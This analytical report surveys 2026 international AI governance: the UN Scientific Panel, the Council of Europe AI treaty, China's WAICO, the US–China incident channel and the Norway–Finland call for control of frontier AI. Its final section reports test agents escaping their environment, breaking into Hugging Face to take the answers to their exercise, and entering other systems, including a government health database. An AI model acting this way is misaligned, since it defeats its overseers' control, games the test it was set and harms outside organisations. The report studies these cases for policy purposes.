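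The racing game from the first section shows why shared science matters. Two states both race if each expects a harm of 2 points when one of them races alone. Suppose a report persuades State A that the true figure is 6, while State B still believes it is 2. B will race whatever A does. The outcome then stays the same, because A estimates that it gets −3 from racing and −4 from holding back alone, so it races too. If both believe the figure is 6, they can both hold back, provided each trusts the other to do so. If both believe it is 10, they can hold back without that trust.

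A report that both Washington and Beijing believe could thus achieve more than a better one that only one of them accepts. This is a reason to have Americans and Chinese on the same panel. It is also why the American vote could be so damaging, since a government that calls the Panel illegitimate is unlikely to revise its estimate of the danger in response to the Panel's findings.

Unlike the IPCC, the AI Panel does not need governments to approve its text line by line, which makes it faster and more independent. Its first report took months, while a full IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, too long for any account of frontier AI to be useful. Line-by-line approval would also have let the United States or China block any sentence about its own companies. The drawback is that no government has endorsed the Panel's conclusions.

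The Panel reports to the Dialogue, which cannot negotiate, so states would need another forum to turn even an alarming and widely accepted finding into an obligation. The Advisory Body compared the Panel to the IPCC and the Dialogue to the yearly UN climate conference, but the climate conference does negotiate, though slowly, and produced the Paris Agreement.

"We can no longer say we did not know," Guterres said at the report's launch, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), and he told governments "do not wait". Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for governments in the global South to influence AI governance. They credited the Panel with moving the UN's attention beyond capacity-building to safety and security, which is a real change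 if it lasts.

Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, doubt that ignorance was ever the main obstacle. They argue that researchers and affected communities had documented many of these harms for years before the Panel existed, and that the problem is a lack of action. This is convincing for harms such as deepfake abuse and intrusive surveillance, but less so for frontier risks such as loss of control, where governments still disagree about how likely they are and better evidence could change their minds.

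Critics and governments in developing countries also want different things. The Group of 77, China and Iran asked for access, capacity and a voice. The South Centre (2026), a research organisation of developing countries, told the Dialogue that commitments needed financing and measurable progress. Aneja and Gupta question the assumption that more access to AI is always good, and ask who profits when poor countries adopt a "brittle and risky technology". Their worry is reasonable where a ministry buys a system that does not work in the local language. But it is a poor reason to leave such countries without the means to test systems themselves, which is part of what the governments are asking for.

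Aneja and Gupta propose that the Dialogue separate harms that still need discussion from those researchers have already documented well. For the well-documented harms, it would set out what it expects of companies and governments, including compulsory disclosure and enforceable red lines. It could also give regulators practical help, such as model contract terms for governments that buy AI systems. The Dialogue could start on the contract terms in May 2027, since governments could use them without a treaty. For enforceable red lines, states would have to give the Dialogue or another body the power to negotiate.

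## The Council of Europe's binding treaty on AI

The Council of Europe has written the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which deals with the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty could impose duties, which the UN's two AI bodies cannot do. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 but was still not in force in early December 2026.

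The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, including Britain, Turkey and Ukraine. It is separate from the EU, although all 27 EU countries belong to it. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the court in Strasbourg that applies it.

### Who negotiated, signed and ratified it

A committee finished outlining a possible treaty in December 2021, and the member governments then ordered a full draft. The EU and eleven non-member states joined the talks, but China did not. The eleven were the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), 68 representatives of industry and civil society observed.

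Albania became the treaty's 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Fifteen of the signatories are member states, five are non-member states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), and one is the EU. No EU country has signed separately. Six of the eleven non-member states that negotiated the treaty have not signed it, including Australia and the Holy See. The Holy See had asked the General Assembly for an international AI organisation in 2023.

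The treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. On the day it opened for signature, the organisation's secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, said she hoped ratifications would follow quickly, Eunews reported. The EU was the first to ratify it, twenty months later, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

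On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database still listed no ratification other than the EU's (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Since the EU is not a member state, its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. Once both requirements are met, the treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. Even if four states had ratified on 24 October, it would not have been in force until 1 February 2027.

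The EU had less to change than most signatories because it had already passed its AI Act. It declared that it would meet the treaty's duties on private companies through that law.

### What a state promises

The treaty places duties on states, which must deal with companies through their own laws and policies. It uses the OECD's broad definition of an AI system, which covers both chatbots and tools for sorting job applications. It sets no special rules for frontier AI, no limit on training compute and no capability threshold.

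The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) first calls on states to keep AI consistent with human rights and to protect elections, courts and public debate from its misuse. It then sets out seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. The principles vary in force, since a state must have measures "to ensure" accountability for harm but need only promote reliability "as appropriate".

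Most of these duties require a state to "adopt or maintain" measures, so its existing laws may be enough. The explanatory report confirms this and says that the treaty creates no new human rights. It also says that states can comply through guidance and other measures without legal force. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but a government accused of doing too little would probably cite it in its defence.

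The treaty requires states to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must continue throughout a system's life and include written records and monitoring. Where appropriate, they must also require tests before a system's first use and after major changes.

Each state must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it judges incompatible with human rights or democracy. This is the closest the treaty comes to a red line, but the treaty itself bans no uses. One government could ban a form of facial recognition that another judged acceptable, and both could be complying.

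The treaty requires states to ensure that people can challenge AI decisions that violate their rights. Authorities must be able to obtain records of systems that could significantly affect human rights, and the people affected must have enough information to contest a decision and somewhere to complain. These duties apply only above certain thresholds, such as when a decision is "substantially informed" by AI, and each state decides how to interpret them.

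### The choice over private companies

The full set of duties automatically covers public authorities and any company acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, a state chooses when it signs or ratifies whether to apply the treaty's principles and duties to companies or to take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. Ukraine has chosen the second option. Norway and the EU have chosen the first, which the EU implements through its AI Act.

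The second option still obliges a state to address the risks from private AI, but the explanatory report says that it can do so without new legislation and may use voluntary measures. A state can therefore meet this binding duty partly through promises that do not bind the companies.

Suppose a woman in a country that has joined the treaty applies for a job at a private firm. The firm uses an AI tool to sort applications, and the tool rejects her. Among equally qualified applicants, it rejects 60 per cent of those from her ethnic minority and 30 per cent of everyone else. She cannot discover this from her rejection letter, so her case depends on records that the employer or the tool's developer holds.

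| What she needs | If the state applies the treaty's duties to companies | If the state takes other measures |
|---|---|---|
| A check of the tool for bias | The state must have measures for assessing and documenting the risk | The state must address the risk, but could use a voluntary code |
| Enough information to contest the rejection | Required if the tool significantly affects human rights and substantially informed the decision | No specific requirement |
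| An authority that will hear her complaint | Required | Only if other laws or treaties provide one |
| Compensation from the employer | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |
| An international body that will hear her case | None | None |

Under the first option, the state might satisfy the treaty with an existing discrimination law and an equality agency that can demand the employer's records. If the agency could see personnel files but not the tool's test results, the state would have to fill that gap. Under the second option, the state could ask recruitment companies to publish their own bias tests. If her employer ignored the request, she might never learn about the difference in rejection rates.

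The second option does not cancel the state's other obligations. If the European Convention on Human Rights already requires it to protect her from discrimination by private employers, it must still do so. She might eventually be able to take the state to the court in Strasbourg, but the judges would apply that convention, not the AI treaty. A Japanese or American applicant could not sue their own government there for a similar failure, even if it had ratified the AI treaty.

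### The Conference of the Parties

If the woman's government did nothing, the treaty's follow-up body, the Conference of the Parties, could do little about it. The Conference consists of representatives of the states that have joined. They can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text, propose amendments and help settle disputes between states. Their recommendations are not binding, although states are expected to consider them in good faith, according to the treaty's explanatory report.

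The Conference has no inspectors and cannot demand documents, impose penalties or hear complaints from individuals. Another state could object to the government's failure, but the two would have to settle the matter by negotiation or another peaceful method they both accepted. The Conference has no fixed timetable. The secretary general convenes it when necessary, and must do so if a majority of its members or the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers asks.

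Each state must report on what it has done about public and private AI, first within two years of joining and then periodically. If the treaty took effect on 1 February 2027, the first reports might not arrive until early 2029. This reporting requirement is close to the self-reporting that Ho and colleagues described as the least intrusive form of international oversight. The civil aviation organisation, by comparison, sends auditors to check what governments tell it.

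The treaty leaves closer supervision to national bodies, which states must give enough independence, power, expertise and money to do the job. The explanatory report allows such a body to sit inside a government department if it is sufficiently distant from the people it oversees. This could work well in a country with strong regulators, but elsewhere the Conference would have to rely mainly on the government's own account of how well its regulator was doing.

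### The exemptions

The treaty does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to AI activities that protect their national security interests, whether an agency or a contractor carries them out, although other international law still applies. The treaty does cover ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. If a system has both security and civilian uses, the treaty covers the civilian ones.

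The third exemption is for research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty would probably cover a trial of a hiring tool on real applicants, but not one on invented applicants. States should still exchange information about serious risks that researchers discover.

These provisions leave large gaps for frontier AI. Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at finding software flaws. During development, the research exemption will probably apply. Once the model is on sale, the company's duties depend on which option its government chose. If an intelligence agency uses the model to protect national security, the state can exempt that use from the treaty. If the army uses it for defence, the treaty does not apply. The full set of duties applies automatically only when a public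 body such as the tax office uses the model.

The treaty does not define "available for use", so it is also unclear whether the phrase covers a model that only its developer's own staff can use. A company could rely heavily on such a model for months before releasing it, and its government could plausibly argue that this was still research.

### Do the exemptions empty the treaty?

Some of the sharpest criticism came from the Council's own Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of national parliamentarians, which had always wanted the treaty to cover private companies. On 18 April 2024 it approved the draft unanimously but regretted the imbalance between public and private actors, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* called this imbalance a potentially significant loophole. The Assembly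 could not close the loophole, but it urged member states to apply the treaty fully to companies, as Digital Watch's *Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe calls for comprehensive application* reported.

The loophole is large, since private companies make nearly all the leading AI models. But whichever option a state chooses, the treaty still covers government use of AI to allocate benefits, assess asylum claims and help decide criminal cases. These uses matter because people can rarely switch to another government. The claim that the exemptions leave the treaty with little effect is therefore too strong overall, though it is much more convincing for frontier AI, where the main risks come from private companies, unreleased models and military or intelligence work.

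Defenders reply that flexibility made wide membership possible. The explanatory report justifies the flexibility by citing the diversity of the negotiating states' legal systems. It also says that a separate clause for federal states was meant to let as many states as possible join. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* also attributes the treaty's coverage of public authorities and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it. The United States would probably not have signed a text that required it to regulate all its AI companies.

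This justification fits some exemptions better than others. Exempting national defence was hardly a concession, because the Council of Europe's founding statute already excludes it from the organisation's work. The choice over private companies was a real concession, and it may have helped bring in states that would otherwise have stayed out. But signatures are a weak measure of success, since none of the twenty states that signed had ratified the treaty more than two years after it opened.

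The delay does not prove that the concessions failed. Ratification is often slow, and Norway, which chose the stricter option on the first day, has not ratified either. States can also change their declarations at any time. The drafters expected those that chose the looser option to do more as their own regulation developed, but states that chose the stricter option can also switch to the looser one.

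### The price of binding form

The negotiators needed more time because the treaty was to be binding. The committee finished its outline in December 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and more than five years will have passed by the earliest date the treaty could take effect. By contrast, the Bletchley and Seoul summits produced promises from companies within about six months, but no government could make the companies keep them.

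Making the treaty binding also made it less precise. States that expect to be held to a text have a reason to keep it general, and this one often lets each state decide what its duties mean. The text would be hard to tighten later, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

A state that joins the treaty has a legal duty to report and to maintain independent oversight, and these duties also bind its next government. That government could leave, but it would have to give formal notice and wait at least three months. This protection is modest, but it is more than the summits offer, since a new host can change their agenda.

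China could join only by invitation after the treaty takes effect, and every party would have to agree to invite it. The treaty's preamble condemns the use of AI for repression, and some parties may object to admitting a government they accuse of it. The United States and China are therefore unlikely to use the treaty to agree on limits to frontier AI.

The best argument for accepting a weak treaty is that states can add stronger agreements to it. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but governments agreed on limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. The AI treaty's preamble also allows for further agreements on specific issues. An agreement on frontier AI would have to cover private companies, unreleased models and security agencies, the areas where the negotiators left states the most freedom.

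## China's proposed world organisation and the US–China incident channel

In July 2026 China opened its own AI treaty for signature. The treaty creates a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. By August, 37 countries had signed it, none of them in the G7 or the EU. In September 2026 the White House announced a channel for the United States and China to communicate about AI incidents.

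### From a speech to a treaty

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). President Xi Jinping promoted it later that year at the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific-rim economies. Tanner and colleagues note that the United States skipped the leaders' part of that summit.

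Less than a year after Li's speech, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) names deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among them. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026) lists eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. The organisation had 38 founding members by 9 November, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026).

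China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, in a decision published by 北京日报 as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). China was the first member to ratify. Russia's government accepted the agreement that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Казаков's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). The first ratification took less than four months, compared with twenty for the Council of Europe's treaty, but China was ratifying its own project, and its legislature rarely resists the government.

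In late 2026 the organisation still existed mainly as a treaty. China's planning agency said in early November that it was trying to make the body operational, according to 经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in Chinese state media. The commentary presents the organisation as the outcome of three years of diplomacy. China published a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building with more than 140 countries as co-sponsors.

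SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists WAICO's first 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen are in the Asian group, which includes Russia, thirteen are in Africa, five are in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three (Belarus, Georgia and Serbia) are in the European group. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these countries cover nearly half of the world's population and territory. The population estimate is generous, since ordinary figures give about 40 per cent, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

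Indonesia and Nicaragua, which asked for a share of the technology at the 2023 General Debate, joined. Kenya, the only African member of the network of safety institutes, also joined, so joining does not mean choosing China over the West, at least for now.

### Sharing technology, with little oversight

The organisation has two main parts. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, SESEC explains. The Council may admit observers and create working groups, and membership is open to any state. SESEC gives three priorities:

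- building AI capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation
- matching countries that need AI systems with suppliers, and supporting open-source development
- helping the UN carry out the Global Digital Compact and its development goals

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, adds two technical functions: harmonising standards and making systems work together. As the organisation's backers describe it, none of these functions involves inspecting developers, licensing models or penalising states, even for building a dangerous model. The founding aims include safe and trustworthy AI, and the Council could set up a working group on testing.

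This makes the proposed organisation very different from the agency that OpenAI's founders proposed in 2023, and closer to the Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues described. It also shares the collaborative's main difficulty, which is that useful systems can be dangerous. This is especially difficult if the organisation promotes models whose weights anyone can download.

Some critics expect the organisation to spread Chinese rules anyway. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Central European research institute CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that institutions shape practice by training officials, setting standards and building networks, and he fears that this one will make state control of information seem normal. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the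 institute, sees the organisation as a framework for things China already does with individual countries, and thinks that treating it mainly as a norm-setting body may be the wrong starting point. She expects any norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents.

Suppose a health ministry adopts a free Chinese model for its clinics. It sends twenty officials to Shanghai for training, and they return with a set of tests and a data format that work well with the model. The next time the ministry buys software, it asks for the same tests and format. It has signed no agreement to use them, but suppliers from elsewhere now have to adapt. China could plausibly gain influence this way, although the ministry might have adopted the same model without joining any organisation.

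The same route could also improve safety. Blablová cites studies finding that some leading Chinese models' safeguards are easier to bypass than those of comparable Western models. If the organisation taught ministries to test for this before buying, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to strengthen their safeguards. At a UN summit in Geneva in July 2026, a Chinese government research academy called for organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models, according to Tanner and colleagues. Shared tests could become the organisation's most useful work on safety, but only if members were free to publish results that embarrassed the host country.

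The organisation's funding is much less clear than its purpose. Blablová wrote in August that little was known about the funding. Xi promised AI training for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions and an AI system for weather warnings. Alicia García Herrero, an economist writing in the same collection, points out that Chinese developers earn little from models they give away and that fierce competition keeps reducing their profit margins. This is a concern for companies expected to keep supplying cheap technology. The organisation could still go ahead, since the Chinese state could pay for training and computing itself, but poorer members would then depend on one donor.

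Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the organisation sits outside the UN system. Its founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter. In 2023 China's vice-president asked for the UN to be the main channel for AI rules. China can argue that the organisation will support the UN's work, but the organisation will also have its own Council, where the United States has no seat unless it joins.

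Guterres gave the project a good deal of legitimacy by attending the launch. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as calling it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He added that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology and that every nation needed a seat at the table. The organisation still falls well short of that standard, because about four-fifths of UN members do not belong.

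### How American policy changed

Under President Biden, the United States tried to lead international work on AI from within the UN. It drafted the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. China supported that resolution, and the United States supported China's resolution on capacity-building that July. Both resolutions were non-binding and neither restricted frontier models, but they showed that the two countries could agree on general principles.

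President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025. Three days later he ordered a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His vice-president, J.D. Vance, told the Paris summit in February that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The first reason for the change was therefore the economic concern that rules would slow an industry in which the United States was ahead.

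The administration added a second reason in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It complained that international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct that did not fit American values, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Li proposed his world organisation three days after the plan came out.

That September Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance". He preferred national sovereignty and cooperation between statesmen, and said a fixation on "so-called existential risk" was one of the obstacles to progress. Five months later the American delegate applied the same policy when she opposed the UN's Scientific Panel, even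 though the panel had no power to control anyone.

The economic argument has some force, since a slow or badly designed global regulator could delay useful products everywhere. It is strongest against licensing and much weaker against exchanging evidence or warning another country about an accident. The administration has made such distinctions itself. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that he would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system, which would need other countries' cooperation.

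The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and other inputs to AI. Tanner and colleagues report that ten partners joined in June 2026, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU. The table compares Pax Silica with China's organisation.

| | World AI Cooperation Organization | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
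| Leading country | China | United States |
| Legal form | Treaty, with a Council and Secretariat | Non-binding declaration |
| Size | 38 founding members in November 2026 | 24 signatories in summer 2026 |
| Main work | Training, access to AI, technical standards | Secure supply chains |
| Known money | Little published | Three planned grants of $1 million to $50 million each |
| Checks on frontier developers | None announced | Not among its stated aims |

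Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. A country in its position benefits when two powers compete for its support, and has little reason to help either one exclude the other. The groups also have complementary strengths, because one controls much of the hardware and the other offers cheap models. Neither group gives its members a say in how an American or Chinese company develops its most capable system.

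American policy may even have helped China recruit. Blablová argues that sudden changes in American rules on foreign access to frontier models could make China look like the more predictable partner. That argument probably applies more to a government choosing a supplier than to one worried about catastrophic risk, because even a predictable supplier cannot recall open-weight models that turn out to be dangerous.

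### From Geneva to Washington

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure", which included export controls on advanced chips. The meeting produced no joint statement, and no second round took place before Biden left office.

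Each side used the meeting to raise the issue the other was least willing to compromise on. The Americans wanted to discuss risk and conduct separately from trade. China considered the chip controls part of the subject because they determined who could build advanced AI.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower question, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement created no inspection system and set no limit on how much an AI system could influence the person deciding, but it publicly committed both leaders to a principle that neither had a good reason to oppose. It also required neither side to give up chips, military secrets or commercial advantage, which probably explains why it succeeded where the Geneva talks had not.

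Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September, when the White House announced the incident channel. The channel fits Trump's stated policy better than a UN agency would, because it gives no third party authority over either government. It also suits China's insistence on sovereignty. Its value depends on whether, when something goes wrong, officials can use it quickly and believe what they hear.

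### What a message could achieve

Suppose an AI agent run by an American company breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials cannot tell whether it is an American attack, the work of criminals, or an agent that exceeded its instructions. They must still decide whether to disconnect the network, complain or retaliate.

They start with a 30 per cent estimate that the intrusion was deliberate. Assume that the US government would report a genuine accident 90 per cent of the time, and would falsely claim an accident 30 per cent of the time if it had ordered an attack. If a message arrives saying that it was an accident, the chance of an attack falls to:

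0.3 × 0.3 ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 12.5 per cent.

That could be enough to stop a retaliatory strike. But if an attacker would always claim an accident, the same calculation gives 32 per cent, so the message is useless. To be useful, it has to contain something an attacker would not want to give, such as a way to shut the agent down or records the victim can check against its own.

The channel also makes silence a form of evidence. Under the original assumptions, hearing nothing from the United States should raise China's estimate of the chance of an attack from 30 to 75 per cent. But if the two countries understand the word "incident" differently, and the United States would report only half of genuine accidents, silence should raise the estimate to only about 38 per cent. If China wrongly expects nearly every accident to be reported, it will be far too suspicious, so a badly defined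 channel could be more dangerous than none.

### Lessons from a Cold War agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with nuclear accidents. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, they set up a direct link for written messages between their capitals. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the United States used it to explain that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged US ship, not to join the fighting.

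A 1971 US–Soviet agreement required each side to warn the other of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Each side also had to give notice if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, if this could lead to war. Certain missile launches had to be announced in advance. The next table applies that design to AI. Its last column is a judgement about what the United States and China could safely make public beyond the existence of the channel.

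| Requirement | The 1971 agreement | The difficulty with AI | Safe to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | Specific nuclear events that could lead to war | Accidents, crimes and attacks can look alike | Yes |
| Contacts | Used the existing hotline between capitals | Companies hold most of the facts | The responsible offices, but not access codes |
| Deadline | Immediate notice | A developer may not notice for days | Yes |
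| Protection of secrets | A warning did not require weapon designs | Details may reveal a flaw that others can exploit | The rules, but not the messages |

An AI agreement could define incidents by their possible consequences, as the 1971 agreement did. A useful first version might cover any AI system that enters the other country's critical infrastructure without permission, copies itself onto servers there, or gives substantial help with a biological weapon. It should include suspected cases, since a government that waits for certainty may report too late. Defining an incident as any harmful AI output would overwhelm both offices with complaints about chatbots.

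Each side needs an office that is staffed at all hours and can quickly reach technical staff, companies and senior officials. A phone line is not enough, because the other side may not take the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular exercises would show whether officials answered and understood one another, and sending a test message takes little effort.

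Moscow and Washington owned the weapons covered by their agreement, and their own radars supplied much of the warning. But an American or Chinese company may learn about an AI incident long before its government does. Each government therefore needs a way to get prompt reports from its own companies so that it can reliably keep its promise to the other.

One workable rule would require a government to send a first notice within an hour of learning of a serious incident, and a fuller account within three days. The first notice would cover only what had happened, whether it was continuing and how to contain it. A single deadline for a complete explanation would encourage officials to delay while they investigated, and an AI agent can do a lot of damage within hours.

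Governments may still stay silent about an incident to avoid embarrassment. The Soviet Union publicly announced the April 1986 Chernobyl explosion only about two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. A rogue AI agent leaves no comparable fallout for other countries to detect, so voluntary honesty matters more for AI and is also harder to verify.

**Secrets.** Warning another country that an AI agent exploited an unrepaired flaw in hospital software could help that country protect its own hospitals or attack someone else's. The sender could first share the network addresses involved and instructions for blocking the agent, then describe the flaw once a repair was available. It could also send a code calculated from its records, as in the verification schemes, and disclose the records later for the recipient to check against the code.

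### A narrow exchange, a wider bargain or no deal

The case for a narrow technical exchange is that rivals can want to avoid the same accident. The two governments could warn each other that an AI agent is out of control without agreeing on censorship, Taiwan or who should lead in AI. Their specialists could also compare tests for dangerous abilities without sharing model weights. Even if the channel went unused, each country would have a list of people to call.

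An incident channel could encourage both states to race, a drawback that supporters tend to overlook. In the racing game from the first section, if the expected loss when one state races is 6 points, both states may hold back and score 4 each, or both may race and score −3 each. If a channel made accidents so much less damaging that this loss fell to 2, both states would race and score 3 each. That is better than racing without the channel, but worse than both holding back. On these figures, the channel is still worth having unless the chance that both would have held back without it exceeds six in seven, and relations between Washington and Beijing do not justify an estimate that high.

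An incident channel would not limit how capable AI systems become. People who want such limits have reason to favour a wider bargain that includes chips, because China's complaints in Geneva show what it wants in return. The United States could allow more chip exports to declared Chinese data centres, and China could accept cameras, chip counts and checks on large training runs there. Both countries would lose something by leaving the agreement. Belfield's proposed chips agreement follows similar logic but would involve more countries.

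Washington has already treated chip controls as negotiable. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue, though he could have asked for inspections instead.

A wider bargain that trades chips for promises is risky because China could withdraw its promises and the United States could not easily recover the chips. With 100,000 H200s, which compute about as fast as the older H100, China could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in roughly a month. The United States could reduce the risk by sending ten shipments of 10,000 and inspecting the sites between shipments. If China expelled the inspectors after the third shipment, it would have 30,000 chips and need a little over three months for the same run. It would still benefit from cheating, but much less, and it would lose the remaining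 shipments.

China also has doubts about relying on American chips, because a future US president could stop the shipments and the reliance might weaken Chinese manufacturers. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's less powerful H20 chip even after Washington allowed its sale. American chips are therefore a less reliable bargaining tool than many Americans assume, and their bargaining value will fall as Chinese chips improve.

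Opponents of any deal argue that China would use talks to gain technology and time while continuing its secret projects. They also think a substantial American lead is safer than a balance between rivals, because the leader could slow down for safety without losing its lead. In China, opponents can argue that limits would preserve an American advantage and that Washington reverses its policies too often to be trusted. These are serious objections to selling chips in return for unverified promises, but they are weaker once inspectors are on site. The argument for a lead also holds only if the leader uses it to slow down.

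These objections are weakest against warnings about accidents. An American official who distrusts a Chinese message can ignore it, and may still learn something by checking the technical details against American networks. The two governments could also keep such warnings separate from trade talks, so that a dispute over chips would not close the channel. If China had to win a concession before reporting that an AI agent was loose in an American hospital, the channel would be least reliable in an emergency.

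## The 2026 call by Norway and Finland and the Security Council debate

The incident channel between the United States and China leaves out every other country, even those where an AI accident might happen. On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the General Debate, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They and leaders from 18 other countries and the European Commission asked for compulsory tests, shared accident reports and possibly a new international institution. Two days later the Security Council discussed frontier AI with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

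### The accidents of summer 2026

The best-known accident began on 9 July. AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They took the answers to the exercise OpenAI had set them, according to *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), an article by the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, Stanciuc reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

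That is roughly one action every 25 seconds, day and night. If a company reported an attack like this after three days, the agents would already have taken more than 10,000 actions.

The answers had little value outside the test. The case alarmed governments because the agents attacked another company even though OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to help defend itself. The company's co-founder Clément Delangue said the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). Restrictions meant to stop attackers had therefore also made American tools less useful to a company under attack.

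Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models also reached other organisations' systems during similar tests. On 23 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who had signed the call, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health database in June.

*AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies also called for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development. Finland's announcement of its joint call with Norway, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), mentions the recent warnings from American company heads. In it, Stubb says countries could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation is the right choice. Støre says the most advanced AI should develop only as fast as people can keep control of it.

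### What the leaders asked for

The leaders call on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. This is more than companies promised in Seoul, where each one judged its own compliance. But the leaders don't ask governments to require the tests by law or to block a model that fails, so the call includes no way to force a company to take them.

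Testing before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in either, because it happened during a test. A rule to address such cases would cover models still in the laboratory and specify how well a company must isolate them and when it must stop a test that goes wrong.

The leaders ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. Reporting will only be useful if everyone counts the same things. If one country records only successful break-ins by AI agents and another also records failed attempts, the first might report three incidents in a year and the second 300, although their companies' models behave identically. The second country would look far more dangerous only because it also counts failed attempts.

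They also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. This helps explain why leaders from Kenya and South Africa could sign the same text as the leaders of Germany and Canada.

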